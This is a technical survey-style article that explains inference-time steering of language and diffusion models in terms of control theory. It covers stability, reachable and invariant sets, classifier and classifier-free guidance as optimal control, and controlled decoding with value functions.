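# Steering generative models during inference as a control problem

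## Generation as a controlled dynamical system

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from examples to produce new text, images or other data. Steering it during inference means changing its output while it runs, without changing the trained weights. Control theory, which engineers use for systems such as autopilots and power grids, studies how to push a changing system towards a goal or keep it within limits. It applies to generative models because they produce their output in many steps, each starting from the result of the last. Mathematicians call anything that evolves this way a dynamical system. Anything a developer or user changes along the way is a control input, and engineers can ask, as they do about an autopilot, how far the input can move the system and whether errors die out.

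### How text and images come out step by step

A large language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has an attention part, through which a token's vector draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and a second part that processes each vector separately. After the last layer the network gives every vocabulary entry i a score z(i), and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

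p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum over all entries j.

The temperature T sets how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token, and at high values it has a substantial chance of picking unlikely ones. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) compares this reuse of output as input to a feedback loop.

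To train a diffusion image generator, engineers add Gaussian noise to clean images step by step until only noise remains. The network learns the direction in which to change a noisy image's pixels to make the image more probable. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025), like the rest of the field, calls this direction the score, ∇ log p(x), which is unrelated to the token scores above. Generation reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, moves a little way along the score, usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until an image is left.

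### Three clocks

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes three clocks for measuring time in a language model: layers, training steps and tokens. The weights are fixed during generation, so the training clock doesn't apply to steering a finished model. Diffusion models add another clock, the denoising step, which standard language models lack. Steering can therefore happen over layers, tokens or denoising steps.

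| Clock | State | Control input | Output | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising time | The noisy sample | An extra drift added to the step | The finished image | Starting noise, and usually fresh noise at each step |
| Layer depth | The activations (the vectors after a given layer) | A vector added to the activations | The scores for the next token | None |
| Token position | The text so far | Prompt tokens, or a reweighting of the next-token probabilities | The most recent tokens | The draw of each token |

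The clocks are nested, because generating one token takes a full pass through the layers, as does one denoising step. A vector added at layer 15 therefore changes the scores for one token, which then becomes part of the input to every later pass. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory in a language model. A vertical trajectory follows one token's vector up through the layers, and a horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's vector at a fixed layer as the text grows. A bound on vertical trajectories does not automatically apply to horizontal ones.

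On all three clocks, the general form is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k),

where x is the state at step k, u the control input, f the rule that carries the state forward, and w the disturbance, meaning whatever the controller's model of the system leaves out. The form fits layers well, because a transformer layer already works by adding an update to its input. It also fits denoising, with fresh noise as part of w. For tokens the plus sign is only a manner of speaking, since nobody can add half a word to a sentence. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, write the rule out properly: at each step either the controller supplies the next token or the model draws it, and the chosen token joins the end of the text.

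When each time step is a layer, the dynamics have no randomness, but the disturbance w is still rarely zero. If the controller uses a linear approximation of each layer, w is the error in that approximation.

### The vocabulary on a single number

Suppose the whole state is one number, with

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

With u and w at zero, the state loses a tenth of its value at each step and settles at 0. This resting point is stable, meaning that a small push away from it stays small and fades. With a factor of 1.1 in place of 0.9, a small push would double about every seven steps. Farid recalls the corresponding test for a state made of many numbers, which is that all eigenvalues of the matrix of first derivatives at the resting point must be smaller than 1 in absolute value.

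Suppose the goal is to hold x at 2. An open-loop controller fixes its input in advance, and u = 0.2 works because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2. But if the true factor is 0.95, the same input carries the state to 4. A closed-loop controller adjusts its input based on the current state, for instance with u = 0.2 − 0.4(x − 2). It also reaches 2 when the factor is 0.9, but ends at about 2.2 when the factor is 0.95, and this tolerance of a wrong model is the main appeal of feedback.

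Steering a language model is closed-loop only if the steering input depends on the observed state. The model also feeds its own output back to itself, but that loop is part of the system being controlled. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) classifies activation steering as state feedback, but its formula adds a constant multiple of a precomputed style vector to the activations regardless of their values, which is open-loop control by the usual definition.

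Disturbances bring in a further notion. If w never exceeds W in size and u is zero, then at every step

size of x(k) ≤ 0.9^k × (size of x(0)) + 10W.

The starting error fades and the disturbance leaves only a bounded error, a property control theorists call input-to-state stability. The feedback u = −0.4x reduces the factor multiplying the error at each step to 0.5 and the bound on the remaining error to 2W.

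The reachable set contains every state that a controller can produce with permitted inputs. If u lies between −1 and 1, w is zero and the state starts at 0, the state can be anywhere from −1 to 1 after one step and from about −6.5 to 6.5 after ten steps, but it can never get to 10. Studies of prompting estimate the same kind of set for the outputs of a language model.

Most safety claims rely on forward invariance, which means that a trajectory that starts in a set never leaves it. Suppose the states from −5 to 5 are safe. Without control, this set is invariant as long as the disturbance stays within 0.5, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. If the disturbance can reach 1, the system is equally stable, but its state can drift to nearly 10. A mild feedback, u = −0.1x, restores invariance, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. A control barrier function gives each state a safety score such that, from any safe state,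 some permitted input keeps the system in the safe set.

### Where a network differs from a machine

Engineers developed these control concepts for physical systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors, and some of the concepts work differently in a neural network.

Models have a finite number of layers, usually between 6 and about 100 according to Farid, so statements about long-run behavior must be replaced with finite-time ones. In the scalar example, an error that enters before the first of twelve layers is still 28% of its original size after the last one, even though the system is stable by the standard definition.

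Attention provides a real example of convergence. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues review proofs, for simplified attention, that all token vectors converge to a common vector as depth grows without limit. In experiments they report, the last layer's output was repeatedly fed back into the first layer. One sentence sent through GPT-2 XL (an OpenAI model from 2019) in this way came out as garbled but varied English after one pass and as "The" repeated over and over after four. Convergence, which a control engineer usually wants, can therefore destroy a text. Language models are not run this way in practice, however. Farid measured the alignment of the vectors in trained GPT-2 during an ordinary single pass, on a scale where 1 means that all of them point the same way. It started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 over the twelve layers. The convergence theorem is sound, but we can infer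 little from it about one normal pass.

Bhargava and colleagues list several differences from classical systems, including that tokens are discrete, that the state grows when each token counts as a time step, and that each token comes from either the controller or the model, never both. Because the text only gets longer, it never returns to an earlier state and so has no resting point in the strict sense. Farid treats a repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase again and again, as an attractor, but this applies only to the most recent tokens. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) avoids the growth by dropping the oldest token once the text exceeds the model's maximum length, which makes the set of states finite, though far too large to enumerate.

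A network is easier to control than a physical machine only in that its dynamics are known. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) reviews methods that learn a model of the dynamics from data to control a system under uncertainty. Someone who has a network's weights already has the exact equations, and can run the system millions of times, observe every part of it and differentiate it. But the function has billions of parameters, so no one can work out its reachable set or its invariant sets by hand or by brute force. Controllers therefore use small approximate models, which reintroduce uncertainty through approximation error.

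The last difference matters most for safety. An engineer can write down a formula for a robot arm's distance from a wall, but no such formula exists for the toxicity of a sentence. In practice, someone trains a classifier that maps the network's state to a toxicity score and defines the safe set as the states with acceptable scores. Soatto and colleagues face the same difficulty when they define a meaning as a class of sentences that a learned function treats as equivalent. That function needs labels from outside the text, usually from human annotators, who can interpret the same sentence in opposite ways. Any error in the classifier is also an error in the safe set, so a proof that the state stays in that set does not guarantee that the text is non-toxic.

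### Four questions for any guarantee

Because of these differences, a claim that a steering method is "provably safe" or "stable" means little until it answers four questions:

- About which system does it hold?
- For which quantity?
- Against which disturbances?
- Under which assumptions?

Proofs often analyze a simplified system instead of the model used in practice. The convergence results for attention, for example, apply to a continuous-time model that omits the feed-forward part of each layer, and real transformers are studied only in experiments.

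A method can control its chosen quantity perfectly and leave the text no better. LiSeCo (linear semantic control), a 2024 method that Nosrati and colleagues describe, moves a layer's activations just far enough to bring a probe's score into the permitted range. The probe is a small classifier that estimates a property such as toxicity from the activations. LiSeCo guarantees the probe's score at that layer, but its effect on the finished text has to be tested. Farid tested three controllers on GPT-2. One raised the temperature when a loop began, another rolled the text back to the loop's start, and the third adjusted the temperature by feedback. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature, which is an open-loop setting. Farid's explanation is that the repeated phrase is in the context, which changing the temperature does not alter.

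A disturbance bound such as 10W is useful only if W is known. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the reverse arrangement, in which a language model sets goals for the controllers of physical machinery. It models a hallucination (a plausible but wrong output) as an error whose probability of exceeding a size ε is at most β(ε). If the machinery's own control loop is input-to-state stable, its error stays bounded in a probabilistic sense, and the bound grows with the model's error and the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each method needs its own β.

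Some results depend more heavily on their assumptions than others. One of the convergence proofs requires a single attention head and a symmetric weight matrix, which ordinary training does not enforce. Nosrati and colleagues find the same weakness in closed-loop activation controllers, including LiSeCo, because these controllers rely on linear approximations that hold only locally. They also find that safety over long texts remains unresolved, and they report no stability guarantee for prompting, the open-loop case.

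### From the first papers to the surveys

Soatto and colleagues published the first formal treatment of language models as controllable systems in May 2023. They described a model as a discrete-time stochastic dynamical system and concluded that, under certain conditions, a user could drive it to any meaningful state by choice of prompt, which is a risk if the user is hostile. They also argued that a designer could build safeguards into the sampling step, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles, and they left stability to later work. Later that year, Bhargava and colleagues published definitions that also allow meaningless strings of tokens, along with experiments on open models.

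*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a parallel line of work. In 2023, Luo and colleagues treated multi-round prompting as an optimal control problem but did not prove stability or convergence. LiSeCo and RE-CONTROL, both from 2024, moved the intervention inside the network. RE-CONTROL learns a value function that estimates future reward from the model's hidden states, then adjusts those states along the function's gradient. The 2025 paper steers with a PID controller, the standard feedback device in industry.

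By 2026 there was enough work to survey. Nosrati and colleagues cover both language models that help design controllers and control methods that steer language models. They conclude that steering language models with enforceable hard constraints "remains largely unrealized". Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, a group that includes two longtime control theorists, treat steering at inference as adding an external controller to a trained network. They describe this approach as young and its results as exploratory.

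Diffusion model researchers took up control theory largely independently. A denoising process with noise at every step is close to the systems studied in stochastic optimal control. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) describes it as common to treat the generative model as the stochastic process and the reward as the control objective. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) uses the same language for both guidance at sampling time and fine-tuning a model on rewards.

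## Classifier guidance in diffusion models as optimal control

Classifier guidance makes a diffusion model produce a chosen kind of image without retraining the model. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced the standard version in 2021. A separate classifier estimates from the noisy sample how likely the finished image is to show, for example, a dog. At each denoising step, the sampler adds a push in the direction that raises this probability. Bayes' rule is enough to justify the method at its basic strength, but people nearly always make the push stronger. Optimal control, the branch of control theory that looks for the input with the best balance of reward and cost, explains what the push optimizes and what goes wrong when it is strengthened.

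### The control problem

Let denoising time t run from 0 (pure noise) to T (the finished image). Over a short time δ, the sampler makes the update

x(t+δ) = x(t) + [f(t, x) + u(t, x)] δ + σ(t) √δ ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. The function f is the model's own drift, the average direction in which it moves the sample. In one common version σ² = 2 and f(t, x) = x + 2∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the density of noisy samples at time t, so the second term is twice the score. The extra drift u is the control input, and u = 0 gives back the original model.

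Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, choose u to maximize

E[ r(x(T)) ] − (α/2) E[ ∫ |u|²/σ² dt ].

Here r is the reward for the finished image, and α sets the penalty for steering. In this work, further training builds u into the model's weights, but the same control problem also describes guidance during sampling.

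The quadratic cost equals α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered model and the original one, measured over whole denoising paths. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign. With and without the control, a single step has Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ²δ and centers uδ apart, so the KL divergence between them is |u|²δ/(2σ²). Adding up the steps gives half the integral above.

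The objective penalizes departures from the original model because rewards are usually learned, and a learned reward is accurate only near the images it was trained on. Uehara and colleagues point out that with no penalty (α = 0), the best output is whatever array of pixels scores highest, even if it doesn't look natural. With any positive α, the optimum stays among images that the original model can produce.

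### Solving for the drift

Define the value function V(t, x) as the best achievable expected reward minus future cost, starting from the noisy sample x at time t. Over a short time, a drift u raises V at the rate u·∇V and costs α|u|²/(2σ²). This is a quadratic in u, and its maximum is at

u* = σ² ∇V / α.

Putting u* back in gives an equation for V, known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

∂V/∂t + f·∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV + σ²|∇V|²/(2α) = 0, with V(T, x) = r(x).

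The squared gradient makes this hard to solve, but it disappears if we substitute h = exp(V/α):

∂h/∂t + f·∇h + (σ²/2) Δh = 0, with h(T, x) = exp(r(x)/α).

The new equation means that h stays constant on average along paths of the *uncontrolled* model. Its value now must then equal its expected value at the end:

h(t, x) = E[ exp(r(x(T))/α) | x(t) = x ], and u* = σ² ∇log h.

The best drift to add, u*, is the noise variance times the gradient of log h, where h is the expected exponentiated reward if the original model finished the image unaided. Mathematicians call this change of drift Doob's h-transform. The control is closed-loop because u* depends on the current state x. Uehara and colleagues show that adding the reward's own gradient instead is correct only at the final moment.

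To see which images come out, look at one step. Under the optimal drift, a move from x to x′ has its original probability multiplied by h(x′)/h(x). Along a whole path the intermediate factors cancel and leave exp(r(x(T))/α)/h(0, x(0)). If h is the same for every starting noise, the finished images follow the *tilted distribution*,

p_tilted(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

where p is the model's own output distribution and Z makes the total 1. Controlled decoding applies the same reweighting to text.

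That condition may not hold, because some starting noises may lead to better images than others. Uehara and colleagues address this by also learning a tilted starting distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, use a noise schedule that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. For the common version of f above, the problem is mostly minor because the mismatch shrinks exponentially with T.

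### A classifier as the reward

Now set α = 1 and let the reward be the log-probability that a classifier gives to the wanted label y, so r(x) = log p(y|x). Then exp(r) is just p(y|x), and its expected value given the current noisy sample is the probability of y given that sample. The optimal drift becomes

u* = σ² ∇log p(y | x(t)),

which is classifier guidance exactly. The tilted distribution is p(x)p(y|x)/Z, which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of images with label y. Zhao, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a lemma. It assumes that the label depends on the noisy sample only through the finished image.

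In practice, people multiply the guidance by a strength γ above 1, which makes images sharper and more typical but less varied. This uses γ times the gradient of log E[p(y|x(T))], whereas the optimal drift for a reward multiplied by γ uses the gradient of log E[p(y|x(T))^γ]. The two differ unless there is no uncertainty left about the finished image, because raising p(y|x(T)) to the power γ before averaging gives a different result from doing so afterward. Stronger guidance therefore does not sample from p(x)p(y|x)^γ, the distribution that the larger reward would produce.

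### Doubling the reward is not doubling the guidance

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the gap. Suppose the clean data is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe y = 2, the clean value plus noise of variance 1. A noisy sample is x = √(1−s)·(clean value) + √s·(noise), where the noise share s falls from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end. Given x, the clean value is Gaussian with mean m = √(1−s)·x and variance s.

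The observation y, given x, then has mean m and variance s + 1. Ordinary guidance is σ² times √(1−s)(2 − m)/(s + 1).

Doubling the reward squares the likelihood, which amounts to halving the observation noise from 1 to 1/2. The optimal drift is therefore proportional to 1/(s + 1/2). Doubling the guidance instead gives 2/(s + 1), or 1/(s/2 + 1/2). The two agree at s = 0, but near pure noise, where s is close to 1, they are about 2/3 and 1, so the doubled guidance is about 1.5 times too strong.

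In this example we can follow the common sampler above from pure noise to the end and solve for the output exactly:

| Steering | Drift proportional to | Mean of output | Variance of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 1/(s + 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Doubled reward, exact h | 1/(s + 1/2) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Doubled guidance | 1/(s/2 + 1/2) | 1.50 | 0.29 |

The doubled guidance overshoots the mean and narrows the distribution too much. Nothing in the example is learned, so the error comes entirely from scaling the drift.

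### Approximating h

Nobody can compute h exactly for a real image model. *Steepest Guidance* notes that h has no closed form and must be estimated numerically, and Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards. Practitioners use one of two shortcuts.

The original shortcut is to add noise at every level to labeled images and train a classifier to predict the label from the noisy images. An accurate classifier gives an accurate h, but the sampler uses the *gradient* of log h, which can be very inaccurate even when h is accurate. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, built an example in 50 dimensions by adding tiny, rapid ripples to the true label probabilities. As the ripples got finer, the classifier's KL divergence from the truth fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while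 the squared error of the guidance stayed at about 0.34. With slightly larger ripples, the divergence fell tenfold while the guidance error rose from about 4 to about 300.

They also prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true label probabilities and its average divergence is ε², the squared guidance error is at most of order dε, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of dimensions. This rate cannot be improved, so cutting the guidance error tenfold can require a hundredfold better classifier. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may not satisfy all the smoothness conditions. Their bound on the final output is also divided by the label's frequency to the power γ. If a label covers one image in a thousand and γ = 2, this makes the bound a million times larger, so I would not expect it to be informative for rare labels.

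A second error appears once guidance is switched on. The classifier learned from noisy versions of the original model's images, but guidance moves the sampler to places where such samples are rare. Oertell, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*, handle this by training in rounds. They guide the model with the current classifier up to a random time, let the original model finish the image, record the reward and retrain on everything collected so far. They prove that the divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks with more rounds, apart from a small error due to the starting noise. The proof assumes that the classifier can represent the true reward distribution. It also assumes that small errors in h give small errors in its gradient, so it doesn't cover Sahu and colleagues' ripples.

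In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with small file size as the reward, the method raised the median score from −101.4 for the original model to −13.6, compared with −51.1 for the best competing method. Generation took 6.06 seconds per image instead of 5.99. The method made some image files smaller by shrinking the subject, pushing it to the edge of the frame or simplifying the scene, which is consistent with rewarding small files.

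The other shortcut needs no classifier trained on noisy images. At every step, a diffusion model can predict the clean image as the average of all clean images compatible with the current noisy one. The sampler evaluates the reward at this prediction and takes its gradient with respect to the noisy sample. This replaces the expected exponentiated reward with the exponentiated reward of the expected image, so it ignores the remaining uncertainty. In the Gaussian example, s drops out of the denominator, so the drift is proportional to 1 instead of 1/(s + 1) for the single reward, and to 2 instead of 1/(s + 1/2) for the doubled one. Near pure noise, these drifts are two and three times their correct strength. Even the single reward now gives a mean of 1.26 and a variance of 0.43, instead of the correct 1 and 0.5.

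Dandapanthula and Boffi analyze a closely related method, which draws a few possible clean images and averages their exponentiated rewards. For Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, a single draw gives the same guidance on average as the predicted clean image. Extra draws help very slowly, because k draws can move the output by at most about √(log k) from the single-draw result. They propose a correction that takes much less computation. When the reward is −λ times the squared distance to a target, the correction divides it at each step by 1 + 2λv, where v is the remaining variance of the clean sample. In the example above, v = s, and the division restores the exact drift.

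The experiments used FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was brightness inside a circle in the top right corner, naive guidance removed the welder from a picture of a welder. The corrected version kept him and scored highly. When the reward was "blueness", naive guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur. The evidence is a handful of pictures rather than a benchmark, but the failures match what the Gaussian formula predicts.

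Their correction leaves another problem unsolved. Suppose the model's outputs form two distant clusters, and the reward is constant within each but lower in one. The exact h steers samples toward the better cluster from far away. The approximation provides no gradient, so half the samples still end up in the bad cluster, however large the penalty. Generating n images and keeping the best one helps, because the probability that all n are bad is only 1/2ⁿ. Sampling-based path-integral methods also estimate h from many simulated endings.

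### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image systems use no classifier at all. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, one network learns both the score for images with a given prompt c and the score for images in general. The sampler then follows

γ ∇log p_t(x|c) + (1 − γ) ∇log p_t(x).

By Bayes' rule, this equals the general score plus γ∇log p_t(c|x), so in theory it is classifier guidance with an implicit classifier. Published guidance strengths use different scales, because many authors count only the part beyond ordinary conditioning. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that plain conditional sampling has strength 1 in classifier guidance but strength 0 on the scale those authors use, on which image generators commonly use 3 to 16.

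At γ = 1, the method samples the right distribution, given exact scores. Above 1, it has the same flaw as scaled classifier guidance. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved the Gaussian example above and found that the resulting distribution also depends on the sampler. Converted to the units used here, the tilted distribution at γ = 10 has a variance of 0.091, but a sampler that adds noise at every step gives 0.053 and a deterministic sampler gives 0.001. Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution.

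Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, with very small steps and fresh noise, classifier-free guidance alternates between a denoising step for the ordinary conditional distribution and a noisy correction towards a tilted distribution with strength 2γ − 1. The process ends before the corrections have converged. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reviews later work and also concludes that guidance does not sample the tilted distribution. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* calls guidance a controlled departure from the h-transform and lists identifying the distribution it does sample as an open problem.

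### Choosing the strength by optimal control

If a constant strength is wrong, control theory might find a better schedule. Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control*, keep the direction of the guidance and treat only its extra strength w (so γ = 1 + w) as the control input. They maximize the expected log-probability of the wanted class minus α times the path divergence from ordinary conditional sampling. The objective reduces, up to a constant, to

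E[ ∫ (1 + 2w − αw²) |∇G|² dt ],

where G = log p_t(c|x) − log p(c) measures how strongly the noisy sample already points to class c. If w had no effect on where the sample goes next, the best choice would be w = 1/α throughout. It does have an effect, so the true optimum varies with time and with the sample. On a small mixture of four Gaussians, they solved the control equation directly and found exactly that.

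For image models, they trained a network that sets the guidance strength w from time alone, because unstable gradients in the score network prevented a version that also depends on the sample. The strength therefore follows an open-loop schedule, though the guidance direction still responds to the sample. They compared this schedule with constant w = 1/α on EDM2, an ImageNet generator, using two model sizes and three values of α. The learned schedule raised a separate classifier's confidence in the correct class by 0.001 to 0.006. However, it worsened the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, in all six cases, for example from 4.14 to 4.86 and from 5.67 to 7.16.

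That is a small improvement for solving a control problem, but it is consistent with the theory because the objective doesn't include FID. The theory also assumes perfect scores, and Azangulov and colleagues warn that optimizing against imperfect ones may compound the errors in those scores.

### Inputs that pass through the network

In everything so far, the control adds to the drift linearly. Pandey, Sofian and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models*, add it to the noisy sample *before* the network processes it, so that the input's effect on the next step is nonlinear. At each denoising step, their algorithm runs a few rounds of gradient descent to find the u that minimizes

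(weight) × (terminal cost at the predicted clean image) + (divergence of this step from the uncontrolled step).

To keep the computation manageable, the algorithm chooses each u as if no later step would be guided, and it uses the predicted clean image in place of the unknown final one. If the control enters linearly and the terminal cost is a classifier's negative log-likelihood, the exact solution of the control problem is again classifier guidance.

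They tested the method on image restoration, where the terminal cost measures the mismatch between a damaged photograph and a damaged copy of the reconstruction. The gains were largest for nonlinear deblurring, where FID on ImageNet was 34.3, against 78.1 for the better of two competing methods and 346.8 for diffusion posterior sampling, which uses the predicted-clean-image shortcut with a linear push. The margin was small on fourfold super-resolution (28.8 against 30.7) and almost zero on filling in missing pixels of face photographs (20.1 against 20.2). For deblurring with an unknown blur, the method took 7 to 18 minutes per image, while the previous best method took 51.

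The divergence penalty helps in practice, since removing it made the images look worse. The nonlinear input's contribution is less clear, because the method also optimizes each step repeatedly and the main ablations vary the weights and the number of steps, not the way the control enters.

*Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* returns to a drift derived from the h-transform, starting at the current noisy sample. It evaluates a reward at the predicted clean image and backpropagates the gradient through the denoising network. If the data lie in a flat subspace and the denoiser is the ideal linear one, the correction provably never points out of that subspace. Real image data are not flat, and the proof doesn't cover the method's faster approximation. In tests on an ImageNet generator, FID still improved from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 steps and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25. The gain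 may well be larger with 25 steps because there are fewer steps in which to correct approximation errors, but the experiments don't establish this.

### What exact guidance guarantees

Guidance with the exact h produces samples from the tilted distribution if the scores are also exact, the steps are very small and the starting noise matches the tilt. As with a learned safe set, any error in the classifier weakens the guarantee.

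Azangulov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds despite the scaling problem. With exact scores, bounded data and a bounded positive strength w, guided samples stay within the set of images that the conditional model could already produce. In theory, strong guidance can therefore badly distort the proportions of those images but cannot add images from outside the set. The theorem does not rule out bad images that the conditional model already produces.

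Tilting makes such images rarer. If bad outputs have a reward lower by R than good ones, their odds fall by a factor of exp(R/α). With R/α = 5, a 1% rate of bad images would fall to about 68 in a million, and with R/α = 10 it would fall to about one in two million. No finite penalty reduces the rate to zero, so a developer who needs zero has to impose a hard constraint, for example with a barrier function.

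## Controlled decoding: steering text with a value function over tokens

Controlled decoding applies guidance to text by scoring every candidate token and reweighting the language model's probabilities directly, which is possible because the vocabulary is finite. The mathematics is easier than for diffusion, where the sampler needs the gradient of h because its sample can move in any direction.

### Decoding as a decision process

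In a Markov decision process, a controller picks an action at each step, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. For text, the state x is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token z, and the next state is xz, which is x with z appended. Suppose a reward r arrives only when the reply is finished. The steered model draws z from q(z|x) instead of the base model's p(z|x), and, as usual, the objective is expected reward minus α times the KL divergence from the base model.

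We can solve this backwards from the end. Let V(x) be the best achievable expected reward minus future cost from x, with V = r for a finished reply. At each earlier state, the controller chooses q to maximize

Σ q(z) V(xz) − α Σ q(z) log[ q(z)/p(z|x) ].

Write Z(x) for Σ p(z|x) exp(V(xz)/α). The expression above then equals

α log Z(x) − α KL(q ‖ q*), where q*(z|x) = p(z|x) exp(V(xz)/α) / Z(x).

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best choice is q = q*. To get q*, we multiply each token's base probability by exp(value/α) and renormalize. This choice achieves the value V(x) = α log Z(x).

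With h = exp(V/α), the last equation becomes h(x) = Σ p(z|x) h(xz). So h(x) is the expected exponentiated reward when the base model finishes the text on its own, as in the continuous-time derivation for diffusion. Multiplying the token probabilities over a whole reply cancels the intermediate factors of h and leaves the tilted distribution. The problem with starting noise doesn't arise here, because every reply starts from the same prompt.

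This simplification requires deterministic transitions, an assumption that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Q♯*. Appending a token meets this requirement because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text. But if a user's answers or search results enter the text during generation, the controller can't reweight them, and h no longer reduces to a single average.

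### Three candidate tokens

Let r be 0 for a safe reply and minus infinity for an unsafe one, so that exp(r) is 1 or 0, and set α = 1. Then h(x) is the base model's chance of a safe ending from x, and the value V(x) is the logarithm of that chance. The rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a safe ending after that token. By Bayes' rule, the result is the base model's distribution conditioned on ending safely.

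| Token | Base probability | Chance of a safe ending | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.49, the chance of a safe ending without steering. The chance rises to 0.68 if the controller steers only this token and the base model writes the rest, and to 1 if the controller also steers every later token using exact values.

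Suppose the estimate for A is wrongly 0.6 instead of 0.2. The steered probabilities become 0.43, 0.39 and 0.17, so the most dangerous token is now the most likely. If we steer only this token, the true chance of a safe ending drops to 0.54, which removes most of the benefit of steering.

The distortion in a token's weight depends on the *ratio* between the estimate and the truth. Estimating 0.003 when the truth is 0.001 triples the weight, though it barely changes the squared error that many scorers minimize in training. Errors can also compound over a long text. Even if every estimate of h is within 1% of the truth, each token can distort the probability of a reply by a factor of up to 1.01/0.99, and over 300 tokens the worst case is a factor of about 400. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) addresses this amplification by backtracking, or occasionally erasing tokens already written.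 Its method adapts a Markov chain Monte Carlo method from theoretical computer science and has proved guarantees for a model of imperfect scorers.

### Learning what a partial text is worth

Computing h exactly would mean averaging over every possible ending, so a network has to estimate it. FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein, trained a network to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would have a desired property. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) connected this idea to reinforcement learning and gave the approach its name.

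"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" calls its value network a prefix scorer and trains it in either of two ways. In the FUDGE version, the base model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. The other version, CD-Q, works because the expected reward of a prefix is the average of the expected rewards one token later. It trains the scorer to match the average of its own predictions over possible next tokens, and uses the true reward only at the end of the reply. CD-Q can learn from replies that the base model didn't write.

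Token-by-token reweighting did well when the reward was reply length, but gave little improvement over the other methods for helpfulness and harmlessness. A blockwise variant worked better. It samples K continuations of some tens of tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats, which makes it a simple relative of receding-horizon search. On reply length, blockwise sampling with K = 6 matched picking the best of 50 full replies, but on helpfulness and harmlessness the variant fell short of picking the best full reply.

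A likely reason is the quality of the scorer. On test pairs of replies that people had ranked, the full reward model picked the preferred reply 71% of the time and each prefix scorer did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that the training data was noisy.

### The wrong average

Even with better data, the prefix scorer would still estimate the expected reward, while the optimal rule uses the logarithm of the average *exponentiated* reward. Mudgal and colleagues' rule is optimal for a narrower problem, in which the controller steers one token and the base model writes the rest.

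Zhou and colleagues show the difference with a small tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding favors the left. But a controller that keeps steering can go right and then choose the path with reward 1. With α = 0.1 and equal base probabilities for the branches, the exact rule goes right more than 99% of the time and has an expected reward of nearly 1, while controlled decoding goes left 62% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.44. As α shrinks to zero, controlled decoding's expected reward approaches 0.1.

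However, the exact rule enters the right branch only because it assumes that later steering will be correct. If the later value estimates fail, the right branch yields an average reward of only 0.05, and a cautious designer might reasonably prefer the certain reward of 0.1.

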